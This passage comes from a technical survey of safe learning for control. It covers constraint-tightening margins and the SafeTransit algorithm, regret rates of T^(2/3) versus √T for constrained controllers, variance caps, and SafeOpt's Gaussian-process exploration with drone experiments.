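Slow policy changes were first used for controllers without limits. *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* explains that small learning steps keep the current policy close to the previous H policies, so a cost calculated as if the policy had never changed is nearly correct. The paper applies the same approximation to the limits and tightens them to absorb its error. Hutchinson and colleagues, who also change policies slowly, point out that earlier learners without limits only had to predict total cost well. A learner that must satisfy a constraint at every step needs a good prediction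 at every step.

### The four margins

The polytope above is exact when the room is known, the policy is constant and there is no exploration. A learner explores an unknown room and changes its policy as it learns, so Li and colleagues tighten the limits by four margins.

| Margin | Why the learner needs it | Size in the simplified room |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | With wrong coefficients, it misjudges past disturbances and their effects | Errors of 0.01 in both coefficients can put an estimated disturbance off by about 0.03 °C |
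| Exploration noise | Random pushes move the state | Pushes of up to 0.01 can add up to 0.1 °C |
| Finite memory | The calculation drops effects from more than H steps back | About 0.5% of a deviation is left after 50 steps |
| Policy change | Recent actions came from slightly different weights | The change from the prompt to the late policy adds up to 8.1/N °C |

The margins needed for exploring and for changing policy add up. Pushes of 0.01 would use all of the late policy's spare margin, so the learner could not also change to that policy at any finite speed. The prompt policy has 1 °C to spare, which is enough for both. A learner that explores must therefore often choose a more cautious policy than it otherwise would.

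The learner can reduce each margin, but each reduction has a drawback. A longer memory gives the learner more weights to optimise, and changing the policy more slowly delays the benefit of the new one. Smaller pushes slow the model's improvement, so the model-error margin stays large for longer.

### SafeTransit

Li and colleagues divide the run into episodes. In the first part of each episode, the algorithm adds random pushes to a policy that leaves room for them. It then re-estimates the system and computes a new policy from the smaller confidence set. It runs this policy without pushes for the rest of the episode, a phase called *pure exploitation*.

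The policy thus changes twice in each episode, and both changes are harder than the one in the simplified room, where a single polytope contained the old and new policies. A new estimate moves the faces of the polytope, and the end of exploration removes a margin. Each policy may therefore lie outside the other's polytope, and a straight path between them may pass outside both polytopes.

Suppose the old polytope allows M₁ between 0 and 3 and M₂ between 0 and 1, and the new one allows M₁ between 0 and 1 and M₂ between 0 and 3. Their union is L-shaped. The straight line from the policy (3, 0) to the policy (0, 3) passes through (1.5, 1.5), which is in neither polytope. That policy might be safe, but the learner has no proof that it is.

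The subroutine *SafeTransit* avoids this by choosing an intermediate policy that lies in both polytopes, such as (1, 1). It moves from the old policy to the intermediate one, and then to the new one, in steps small enough for the policy-change margin to cover. Since both polytopes are convex, the first part of the path stays inside the old polytope and the second part stays inside the new polytope.

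This works only if the polytopes overlap, which depends mainly on the strictly safe linear policy. By assumption, this policy keeps the true system a certain distance inside its limits under every possible disturbance. A disturbance-action policy with a long enough memory can imitate it closely. If the margins are small compared with that distance, the imitation passes the tightened test for every estimate the algorithm makes, so it lies in every polytope. Every optimisation then has a solution, and any two successive polytopes share at least one policy. Dean and colleagues left this property, called recursive feasibility, for future work.

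In the simplified room, the prompt policy could be the strictly safe policy. The algorithm does not have to find this policy or pass through it, because the proof only requires that it exist. However, model error can count against the policy twice. We assume the policy is safe on the true system, but the algorithm checks it on the estimated system, where it may look worse, and then subtracts a margin for model error.

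### A guarantee for the whole run

As long as every confidence set contains the true system, the four margins cover everything that can push the state towards a limit, including during the transitions. With a failure allowance of p/(2e²) for episode e, the state stays within its limits for the whole run with probability at least 1 − p.

The shrinking allowance widens the estimation error bound, but the extra data in later episodes narrow it by far more. If each episode were twice as long as the one before, 20 episodes would cover about a million steps. With p = 0.05, the allowance would fall from 0.025 in the first episode to about 0.00006 in the twentieth. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1 over the allowance, so this drop would widen it by at most about 60%.

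Safety and learning also depend on each other in this proof. The error bound requires states and inputs to stay bounded, which the safe policy ensures. The next policy is safe because the error bound held in the previous episode. These guarantees start from the initial confidence set, and if one fails, the later ones no longer follow.

### Why the learner stops exploring

Li and colleagues prove that regret, measured against the best safe linear controller chosen with full knowledge of the system, grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows faster than the √T rate for systems without limits, and a rough calculation explains the difference.

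Without limits, the cost is nearly flat around the best controller, so a small estimation error raises it only in proportion to the square of the error. With limits, the best controller may lie on the edge of the polytope, where the cost would keep falling if the edge were further out. Stopping short of the edge then raises the cost in proportion to the margin. An estimation error of 0.01 adds on the order of 0.01 to the cost per step, rather than 0.0001.

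In a run of T steps, suppose the learner explores for the first D steps with pushes of a fixed size. This exploration adds regret proportional to D and leaves an error of about 1/√D. The safety margin for that error adds regret of about T/√D over the rest of the run. The two sources of regret balance when D is about T^(2/3), which makes the total regret about T^(2/3) as well. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would need roughly 10,000 steps of exploration.

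A learner that never stopped exploring would have to leave room for its pushes at every step. With pushes of size s, this margin would add about sT to the regret over T steps. The pushes would also leave an error of about 1/(s√T), which would add about √T/s. The total is smallest when s = T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). This matches the weaker bound that Li and colleagues obtain without pure-exploitation phases. For a million steps, that is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 when the learner explores in short bursts. Short bursts reduce regret because the learner gives up space near the limits only while it is collecting data.

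The T^(2/3) rate is an upper bound on this algorithm's regret, so other methods may do better. Recent √T results use different assumptions or provide different guarantees. A presentation by Hutchinson and colleagues lists constraints that must hold for every possible disturbance as a question for future work.

### What the engineer has to supply

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: bounded noise, a small initial set of plausible systems, and a strictly safe linear policy. The algorithm's own data do not establish that any of them hold.

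The noise bound is the easiest to get wrong. In the simplified room, the late policy keeps the temperature within 1.9 °C of the target if disturbances never exceed 1 °C. If they can reach 1.1 °C, the worst case is 2.09 °C, which exceeds the 2 °C limit, so the policy is no longer safe. Assuming a larger maximum disturbance is more cautious, but it shrinks the polytope. If the assumed maximum is above 2 °C, the polytope is empty, because a single disturbance can break the limit before the controller can respond.

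Checking that a strictly safe linear controller exists takes some work even when the system is known. *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* suggests tightening the limits by some amount, searching numerically for a safe linear controller, then reducing the amount and searching again until the solver finds one or the amount becomes negligible. For an unknown system, an engineer would have to show that such a controller exists for every system in the initial set, which is easier when the set is small.

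### Evidence from simulation

The theory has had limited testing. As of November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed the 2021 paper only as a preprint in its entry for the first author, *Yingying Li 0005*. *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) follows up on the estimation step and includes simulations. It studies how well a learner can estimate a system while its policy keeps changing.

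Like the 2021 error bound, theirs covers any policy that keeps states and inputs bounded. The proof shows that random pushes are enough to estimate the system, which requires data that vary in every combination of state and input. The system's own noise provides the variation in combinations that consist mostly of the state, and the random pushes provide it in those with a substantial share of the input. A policy cannot cancel fresh noise of either kind because it can only react to the past. The result matters for SafeTransit, which changes the policy in the middle of a run.

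The simulations use a system with one state and one input, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.9u(t) + w(t), which is unstable without control. The disturbance w(t) is at most 1, and the state and input must stay between −10 and 10. The controller is given only ranges for the two coefficients, 1.0 to 1.2 for the first and 0.9 to 1.1 for the second. The true values are the hardest combination in these ranges, because deviations grow fastest and the input has the least effect. The controller plans five steps ahead using a central estimate. It surrounds the plan with a *tube* wide enough to contain every trajectory the uncertainties allow, and keeps the whole tube within the limits.

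In one task the controller held the state near zero, and in the other it followed a target that swung slowly between −8 and 8. Each experiment ran 15 times. In the tracking task, the states and inputs stayed within their limits even when the target approached the boundary. In both tasks, estimation error fell with time and tended to be smaller with larger pushes, but pushes that were too large left the planning problem without a solution. Estimates were better in the tracking task because following a moving target also excites the system somewhat.

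These results support the use of margins and the claim that a cautious controller can still learn. They do not test SafeTransit, because the controller kept its original model and tube while the estimates improved. For future work, the paper lists a regret analysis and using better estimates to adjust the tube.

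## What safety costs in performance

Li and colleagues' safe learner has regret of order T^(2/3) over T steps, while the best learners without safety limits achieve √T. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 against 1,000, or 0.01 against 0.001 per step, before constants and logarithms. Two recent results bring the rate for safe learners down to √T, under different conditions.

| | Li and colleagues | Schiffer and Janson | Hutchinson and colleagues |
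|---|---|---|---|
| Regret rate | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |
| System | Any number of states and inputs | One state, one input | Any number of states and inputs |
| Noise | Bounded | Known distribution without heavy tails | Gaussian |
| Promise | Whole-run, for state and input | Whole-run, for the expected next state | Per-step, for state and input |
| Benchmark | Best safe linear controller | Best truncated linear controller | Best linear controller under the same per-step limits |

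The rates describe long runs and omit logarithmic factors that are not small. If the √T bound had one more factor of log T than the T^(2/3) bound, it would be larger in almost any run shorter than 24 million steps.

### Why √T is the floor

Simchowitz and Foster proved that no learner can beat √T on every problem without limits. The same is true of safe learners on problems with limits, because a problem without limits is a special case in which the limits are so wide that no sensible controller reaches them. The lower bound is of order √(m²nT) for a system with n state components and m inputs, so it is about 14 times as high for a drone with 12 state components and 4 inputs as for a system with one of each.

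A regret of √T is also hard to see in practice. One example is the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with Gaussian noise w(t) of variance 1 and a cost of x² + u² per step. Without limits, the best controller is u = −0.54x, which costs 1.48 per step on average. Over a million steps, its total cost is about 1.48 million, with a standard deviation of about 2,400 from run to run, so random variation can hide a regret of √T, which is 1,000 here.

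### What the learner is compared with

Regret counts only the excess over a benchmark, so a poor benchmark makes a learner look good. Suppose the expected next state in the same system has to stay between −1 and 1. Under u = −Kx, the expected next state is (0.9 − K)x. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, x will eventually be large enough to break the limit unless K is exactly 0.9. Schiffer and Janson point out that only one linear controller is therefore safe. With K = 0.9, it cancels every deviation completely, at a cost of 1.81 per step.

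Schiffer and Janson use a stronger benchmark in their √T paper, published at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference (L4DC) in June 2026. This benchmark, the *truncated linear controller*, follows u = −Kx but aims exactly at the limit whenever that rule would overshoot it. With K = 0.54, the expected next state under the linear rule is 0.36x, so the controller departs from the rule only when x is more than 2.78 from zero. This happens in about one step in a hundred, and the cost stays at about 1.48.

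Over a million steps, the two benchmarks differ by about 325,000, so a learner could have zero regret against the safe linear controller and still have regret of about 325,000 against the truncated one. The difference is usually smaller with bounded noise, because more linear controllers are then safe. But any difference grows in proportion to T, so no regret rate against the linear controller can make up for it. The truncated class may not contain the best safe controller either. In a companion paper from 2024, Schiffer and Janson leave open whether any learner can achieve √T, or even T^(2/3), regret against the best of *all* safe controllers.

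The companion paper also shows how to turn a limit on the actual state into one on the expected next state. The engineer divides the allowed risk for the whole run by the number of steps, using the union bound, and subtracts from the limit a margin that the noise exceeds with only that probability at each step. With noise variance 1, a million steps and a total risk of 5%, the margin is 5.45. To keep the actual state within 6 of zero for the whole run, the controller must keep the expected next state within 0.55. No controller could meet a limit of 5 at this risk, because even one that kept the expected next state at exactly zero would cross the limit in more than 40% of runs.

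### From T^(2/3) to √T with one state and one input

Like Li and colleagues' method, the simpler algorithm in the companion paper has regret of order T^(2/3) because the estimation error left after a warm-up of about T^(2/3) steps (10,000 in a million) adds a proportional amount of regret at every later step. During the warm-up, the algorithm adds random pushes to the starting safe policy. Afterwards it uses the best controller for the estimated system and *clips* any action that might be unsafe, moving it to the nearest action safe for every plausible system.

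The √T algorithm stops its warm-up after √T steps, which is 1,000 steps when T is a million. The error is then still about T^(−1/4), or 0.03. If this error persisted and added 0.03 to the regret at every later step, the total regret would be about 31,600, worse than before. Schiffer and Janson avoid this by treating two cases separately, depending on whether the noise is large enough for the limits to matter.

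In the example, a safe controller never aims beyond 1, so the state cannot exceed 1 plus the largest possible noise. The best unconstrained controller aims beyond 1 only when the state exceeds 2.78. If the noise never exceeds 1.78, the safety limit therefore never affects this controller.

When the noise is below or only slightly above this threshold, the algorithm uses the unconstrained controller that is best for its warm-up estimate. Near the optimum of an unconstrained problem, the extra cost grows with the square of the error, so an error of 0.03 adds about 0.001 per step, or 1,000 over a million steps. The algorithm still has to clip some actions, but on at most about 3% of steps. Each clip adds about 0.03 to the cost, or another 1,000 in total.

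When the noise is larger, the limits affect which controller is best, and the cost rises in proportion to the estimation error. The algorithm now works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. It starts each round by re-estimating the system from all its data, then follows the best truncated controller for the new estimate, clipped where necessary. This gives √T regret only if the error keeps shrinking like 1/√t after the random pushes have ended. The errors then add up to about 2√T, or 2,000 over a million steps.

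### Why limits can speed up learning

A learner that uses u = −0.54x without random pushes cannot distinguish the true coefficients (0.9, 1) from (1.008, 1.2), because both pairs give an expected next state of 0.36x.

At x = 4, the linear rule would choose u = −2.16, and the expected next state would be 1.44 whether the coefficients are (0.9, 1) or (1.008, 1.2). Because of the limit, the truncated controller chooses −2.6 instead. The expected next state is then 1 under the first pair and 0.91 under the second, so every such step helps to tell the two pairs apart. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". Departing from the linear rule for safety supplies the excitation that would otherwise require random pushes.

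The effect on learning speed can be large. Without limits, a learner with √T regret must keep its exploratory pushes small, which leaves an error of about T^(−1/4), or 0.03 after a million steps. With free exploration, the error falls to about 1/√T, or 0.001.

For this to work, the state has to reach the clipping region often enough. Schiffer and Janson prove that at every step without clipping, the state has a fixed chance of moving up by a fixed amount, so clipping occurs on a constant fraction of steps. To ensure this, the algorithm picks the plausible system whose best controller leaves the largest share of each deviation uncorrected, rather than using its best estimate directly. This choice sends the state to the limit more often.

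However, a constant fraction can be small. In the example, the controller clips about 1% of its actions, most of them only slightly. This clipping separates the two coefficients about as well as random pushes of size 0.016 would. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, the equivalent pushes would be about 0.07. The learner learns more under tighter limits, but the best safe controller performs worse.

The result covers only systems with one state variable and one input. In larger systems, a single action may not bring the expected state back within its limits, and Schiffer and Janson write that safety under unbounded noise then has no clear definition. The algorithm also has to know T in advance, because T sets the length of the warm-up. Schiffer and Janson expect that alternating between exploring and exploiting would remove this requirement, but they have not proved it.

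### Optimistic about direction, pessimistic about size

For larger systems, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh borrow a technique from a simpler problem. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) studies a learner that chooses an action each round and observes a noisy reward and a noisy measurement of a quantity, such as side effects, that must stay within a limit in every round. The reward and the limited quantity both depend linearly on the action, with unknown coefficients.

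Suppose a clinic can give one of two drugs, and side effects must not exceed 1. Each milligram of either drug has a benefit of 1. Drug A is known to cause 0.5 of side effects per milligram, so its largest safe dose is 2 mg. Drug B could cause between 0.25 and 1 per milligram, so its largest safe dose is between 1 and 4 mg. A learner that compares only doses known to be safe would choose 2 mg of A over 1 mg of B in every round, and so would never collect the data to show whether 4 mg of B is safe.

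*Scaled-back optimism* separates the choice of drug from the choice of dose. The learner chooses B because B could have a benefit of 4, but gives only 1 mg, which is safe even in the worst case. The measurement narrows the range for B. The dose can rise if B turns out to be mild, but if B turns out to be harsh, its best possible benefit falls below 2 and the learner returns to A.

With d unknown coefficients per function and a limit of b, Hutchinson and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T/b, up to logarithms. The rate is √T because the learner gains information about a direction each time it uses it, so it needs no separate exploration phase. After k uses, the uncertainty about a direction is about 1/√k, which sums to about 2√T over T rounds. The factor 1/b arises because doing nothing satisfies the limit with a slack of b, and the learner scales its actions back towards doing nothing.

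Earlier algorithms chose only from actions already known to be safe, compensated by inflating the uncertainty about rewards by a fixed factor, and reach the same general rate. Hutchinson and colleagues found that scaling back does better when the limits are less restrictive. If the best direction beats all the others by a fixed gap, their algorithm chooses a wrong direction only about (log T)² times over T rounds.

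### A limit as a cap on variance

To use this technique in control, Hutchinson and colleagues need a description of policies in which scaling back makes sense. With Gaussian noise and a fixed linear controller, the states and inputs settle into a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. How often a quantity crosses its limit β then depends only on its variance. The probability of staying below β is at least 1 − δ exactly when

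variance ≤ β² / z²

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. For a limit of 3 and noise of variance 1, the caps are:

| δ | z | Largest allowed variance | Expected violations allowed in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 10,000 |
| 0.00135 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1,350 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 0.94 | Impossible |

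The last row is impossible because the state always contains the latest noise, which alone has a variance of 1. At δ = 0.00135, only a controller that cancels every deviation completely works. Each guarantee applies to a single step, so even the strictest achievable one allows 1,350 expected violations in a million steps.

The cap also depends heavily on the noise being Gaussian. In a presentation, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest extending the method to other noise with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value from the variance alone. For δ = 0.05 and a limit of 3, it allows a variance of only 0.47, about a seventh of the Gaussian cap. With noise of variance 1, the smallest δ it can guarantee is 0.1.

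The presentation includes a test system in which the limit conflicts with the cost. It has two state components, and the noise in each has a variance of 0.7:

x₁(t+1) = 0.95x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t) + 0.1u(t) + w₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u(t) + w₂(t)

Most of the cost comes from x₁, but the input mainly moves x₂, which has to stay below 2 with probability 0.9. This caps the variance of x₂ at 2.44. With no input, x₂ has a variance of only 0.93, but x₁ has a variance of 7.4 and the cost is 7.6 per step. Without the cap, the lowest-cost controller reduces the variance of x₁ to 2.2 and the cost to 2.8, but it raises the variance of x₂ to 2.7, which is over the cap. A safe learner has to find a controller between these two without knowing the coefficients.

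### Planning with variances

The algorithm searches over covariance matrices rather than controllers because averaging two safe controllers can produce an unsafe one, as the earlier example with p and v showed. A covariance matrix lists the variance of every state and input, and how each pair varies together. If two policies are safe, the average of their steady-state covariance matrices also belongs to a safe policy, because its expected cost and the variances subject to safety limits are the averages of the original two. This policy is generally a linear controller plus random noise in the input.

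The algorithm starts with a warm-up of random inputs, then replans each time the determinant of its data matrix V doubles. To plan, it estimates the system by least squares and looks for the lowest-cost covariance matrix that meets the caps. Since the true system is uncertain, it assesses each candidate optimistically. In the scalar example, the settled variance v under u = −0.54x satisfies v = 0.36²v + 1, so v is about 1.15. If the allowance for uncertainty is 0.1, the algorithm can plan as though the noise contributed only 0.9, which lowers v to about 1.03.

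This search is a *semidefinite program*. It minimizes a linear objective subject to linear constraints and the requirement that no combination of states and inputs has negative variance. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. The resulting plan's objective value is no higher than that of the best safe linear policy, up to small corrections, but the plan may break a limit on the true system.

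The algorithm therefore scales the plan back towards the *zero policy*, which applies no input. By assumption, this policy is stable and satisfies every limit with some slack ε. The algorithm scales back only as far as needed to reach a *pessimistic set*, where each constrained variance stays under its limit even after adding a margin for uncertainty. If an engineer has a different safe linear controller, the algorithm can treat it as part of the system and learn only the adjustments to it.

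In the two-state system, suppose the optimistic plan puts the variance of x₂ at the cap of 2.44, with a margin of 0.3, and the zero policy gives a variance of 0.93, with a margin of 0.1. A mixture of 82% plan and 18% zero policy just passes the test. This adds roughly 0.8 to the cost per step because the zero policy has a much higher cost. If both margins were ten times smaller, a mixture with 98% of the plan would pass, and the extra cost would be about 0.09. As in the drug example, the margins shrink for the policies the learner actually uses, so the total extra cost of scaling back grows only like √T.

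### Making the system follow the plan

A plan that satisfies the caps is of little use unless the actual variances stay close to the planned ones at every step. Hutchinson and colleagues use two techniques to ensure this.

One is delayed data. When the algorithm estimates the system, it ignores data from the last ρ steps, where ρ grows like log T. If the controller used the latest measurements, it would depend on the same noise that shaped the current state. The state would then no longer be Gaussian, and the formula for the cap would not apply. With the delay, the current controller is fixed and the current state is Gaussian, given everything up to ρ steps ago. The effect of the state from ρ steps ago on the current state has shrunk to about 1/T.

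The other is slow mixing, for the same reason that Li and colleagues change policies slowly. At each step, the working target Σ(t) moves a small fraction ζ of the way to the new plan Σ_new:

Σ(t) = Σ(t−1) + ζ (Σ_new − Σ(t−1))

At each step, the target covers a fraction of its remaining distance to the new plan. This fraction is on the order of 1/√T, or about 0.1% for a run of a million steps, so the target takes about 700 steps to get halfway and 2,300 to cover 90% of the distance. Each change of plan adds a performance loss on the order of √T. Because a run has only about log T changes, the total loss is also on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

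### The price in waiting time and constants

The main theorem applies only to runs longer than a minimum horizon, T_min. For these runs, the settings can be chosen so that each limit holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret is at most C√T with probability at least 1 − δ/T. T_min and C depend on the number of states and inputs, the slack ε, the risk δ and several other quantities, and the theorem's bounds on both grow as ε or δ shrinks.

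The slack ε has an especially strong effect. The size of the random inputs during the warm-up is proportional to ε, because the zero policy has to stay within the limits despite them. Once these inputs are small, the length of the warm-up grows with the inverse square of their size, so halving ε makes the warm-up four times as long. Halving ε also multiplies the part of the regret bound that covers scaling back by at least four. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies that part by at least 3.5.

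With the explicit settings that Hutchinson and colleagues give in an appendix, the warm-up lasts more than 90,000 × √T steps, where T is the number of steps in the whole run. For a run of a million steps, the warm-up would need more than 90 million. It fits only into runs of more than 8.1 billion steps, which would take over 15,000 years at one step a minute, as in the air-conditioned room, or about 94 days for a controller that acts a thousand times a second. Further factors in the formula make the warm-up even longer.

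The proof of Schiffer and Janson's result also works only for very long runs. One of its lemmas requires an estimation error below 1/(log T)^46. The warm-up leaves an error of T^(−1/4), which is that small only when T exceeds about 10^574.

These figures reflect how the proofs work more than how the algorithms behave. Even without limits, the constants in such proofs can be far too large. Simchowitz and Foster bound the extra cost of acting on a wrong estimate by a constant times the squared error. For the scalar example, their formula gives a constant of about 3,300, while a direct calculation for small errors gives about 2. A safe learner may therefore perform well in much shorter runs than its theorem covers, but an engineer would have to confirm that by simulation.

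Schiffer and Janson's clipping rule depends less on the length of the run. The algorithm computes its error bound from the data and prior knowledge, so an engineer can check at any step which actions are safe for every plausible system. The rule fails only if the true system lies outside the plausible set or if no action passes the check. In Hutchinson and colleagues' method, the margins come from the formulas with the large constants. Smaller margins might work just as well, but the theorem would no longer apply.

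Safety therefore need not worsen the regret rate, but it can still reduce performance through the constants, the waiting time and the benchmark. Over a million steps, improving the rate from T^(2/3) to √T lowers regret by about 9,000, ignoring constants, whereas the choice of benchmark in the scalar example made a difference of 325,000.

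## SafeOpt: growing a safe set without a model of the system

All the methods so far assume a linear equation for the system and learn its coefficients, but often nobody has such an equation. An engineer tuning a drone's controller may not know how the manufacturer's on-board electronics respond, but can pick a setting, fly the drone for five seconds, and measure how well it followed its course and how fast it rotated. Each trial tests one setting and returns noisy scores, one for performance and one for each safety limit. The engineer wants to find the best setting without trying an unsafe one.

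Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed this problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and proposed an algorithm for it, *SafeOpt*. In their version, each setting x has a single score f(x), and x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. A trial returns f(x) plus noise. Trials do not affect each other, unlike actions in control or reinforcement learning, which change the state from which the next action starts. The learner can therefore move directly from any safe setting to any other, without needing anything like SafeTransit.

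### Predicting the score of an untried setting

To judge a setting before trying it, the learner has to assume that similar settings have similar scores. SafeOpt expresses this assumption with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance of the scores at two settings. A common choice is

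k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly scores can change between settings. The scores at two settings have a correlation of 0.88 when the settings are half a length scale apart and 0.01 when they are three length scales apart.

After some trials with results y, the predicted score at x has this mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

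K contains the kernel values for every pair of tested settings, k(x) contains those between x and each tested setting, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise. If λ is 0.01, the prediction before any trial is 0 ± 1, and a single trial returns a score of 1, then the prediction at the tested setting becomes 0.99 ± 0.10. Half a length scale away it is 0.87 ± 0.48. Three length scales away it is 0.01 ± 1.00, so the trial barely changes the prediction there.

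One standard deviation is not enough for a safety guarantee, because the interval has to contain the true score at every setting and after every trial. The learner therefore uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x). Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a suitable β from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ) √( 2 log( √det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

R and δ have the same meaning as in the linear case. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, which measures how large and wiggly f is relative to the kernel. If the kernel describes linear functions, βσ(x) equals the margin β√(zᵀV⁻¹z) from linear control, with B in place of S. A single δ again covers the whole run, and B, like S, has to come from prior knowledge.

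### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

SafeOpt starts from a *safe seed*, one or more settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. In its original form it also needs a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. Before each trial it computes the lowest and highest plausible score of every setting, low(x) and high(x), and sorts the settings into three overlapping sets:

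- **Certified safe set:** every setting x′ for which some already certified setting x satisfies low(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h. Even if the score falls as steeply as L permits, x′ is still safe.
- **Possible maximisers:** certified settings whose highest plausible score is at least as large as the best low(x) in the certified set.
- **Possible expanders:** certified settings x with high(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some uncertified x′. If the score at x turned out as high as it plausibly could, x′ would become certified.

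SafeOpt then tries the possible maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval. It uses the lower ends of the intervals to determine which settings are safe and the upper ends to determine which are worth trying.

Take a dial with settings from 1 to 20, a threshold h = 1, and a score that can change by at most L = 0.5 per notch. The seed is setting 3. After a few trials at settings 2 and 3, the certified settings might look like this:

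| Setting | Plausible scores | Possible maximiser? | Possible expander? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 to 1.8 | No, setting 3 scores at least 1.9 | Yes, it could certify setting 1 (1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3) |
| 3 | 1.9 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes, it could certify settings 1 and 5 (2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3) |
| 4 | 1.4 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes, it could certify setting 5 and more |

Setting 3 certifies setting 4, because 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, but not setting 5, because 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9. SafeOpt tries setting 4 next because it has the widest interval. If the trial narrows that interval to between 2.2 and 2.6, settings 5 and 6 become certified, since 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 even for setting 6. Setting 7 remains uncertified, because 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7.

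### The best setting within reach

SafeOpt can certify a setting only if every setting between it and the setting used to certify it is also safe. If the dial's scores drop below 1 at settings 8 and 9 and then climb to 3.5 at setting 15, SafeOpt will never try setting 15. Sui and colleagues accept this limit because no algorithm could use the same information to establish that setting 15 is safe. They judge SafeOpt against the best setting that a learner could reach through a chain of certified steps if it could measure each score to within ε.

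That reachable set can be smaller than the connected safe region around the seed. Suppose four neighbouring settings have true scores of 1.9, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.9. All four are safe, but a learner moving from the left cannot get past the second. Its slack of 0.4 is less than the 0.5 that the score could drop in one notch, and the first setting is too far away to certify the third. A dial with half notches would let the learner reach the third and fourth settings, but there would be twice as many settings to consider.

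The theorem makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after t* trials the setting it recommends is within ε of the best reachable score. The first promise is a whole-run guarantee, though it covers the setting's score f(x) and not the noisy result of each trial. The time t* is the smallest number that satisfies

t* / (β̃ γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

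where N is the number of settings reachable with exact measurements and γ is the most information that t* trials could provide about f. C depends on the noise, and β̃ is the square of the multiplier in Sui and colleagues' own confidence intervals, which contains the term 300γ log³(t/δ). With 100 reachable settings, noise of size 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this requires more than 100 billion trials. As with the regret theorems for control, SafeOpt can do well far sooner than its proof requires. The safety promise has no such waiting time and applies from the first trial.

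### From recorded data to a flying drone

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with *GP-UCB*, an algorithm that always picks the setting with the highest plausible score and ignores safety, and with a version of GP-UCB restricted to certified settings. On 100 random functions, the restricted version sometimes got stuck. It chose only by plausible score, so it could skip mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set even when trying them would have allowed better ones to be certified. SafeOpt had lower regret on average because it tries expanders regardless of their own scores.

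Two further tests replayed recorded data. In one, the algorithms recommended films, and a recommendation counted as safe if the user had rated the film at least as high as the average of all ratings. SafeOpt's first four recommendations to one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, were all safe, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. The other test used muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats. In both tests, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and rarely chose anything unsafe. However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel for the spinal test to the same data, so SafeOpt started with a better estimate of smoothness than it would have had for a new patient.

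Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, applied the method to a real four-rotor drone. They gave each safety limit its own score and Gaussian process predictions, and certified a setting only if it met every limit. In practice, they also dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified a setting when its own lowest plausible safety scores were acceptable. This version keeps the safety guarantee, but the proof that it explores the whole reachable set no longer applies.

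In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The algorithm tuned two gains, starting from a stable but slow pair. Its search range included gains certain to cause a crash. The only safety requirement was that no setting should perform much worse than the first. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response and had not tried an unsafe pair.

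The same kind of requirement failed with a second, nonlinear controller. The performance score measured only how closely the drone followed its target position, so aggressive manoeuvres scored well. The algorithm moved towards settings that produced them but also amplified measurement noise, until the drone crashed badly enough to end the experiment. The team then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before crossing that limit. The certificate covers only what the engineer chose to measure, so a badly chosen safety score can lead to a crash even if the statistics are sound.

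Conditions outside the learner's control, such as battery level or weather, can also change which settings are safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues include these *contexts* in the kernel, so that trials in one context also inform predictions in similar ones. A new context can still leave the certified safe set empty, since the seed may be safe only in the old one. Their theorem assumes this never happens. If it does, they suggest that the algorithm stop and ask an expert for a safe setting. In their experiment, they avoided the problem by controlling the context, which was the drone's speed. The drone first flew a circle at 1 metre per second, and they raised the speed only as far as some setting was still certified safe. It reached 1.8 metres per second, using gentler settings than the best ones at the lower speed.

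### Regret, and a looser kind of caution

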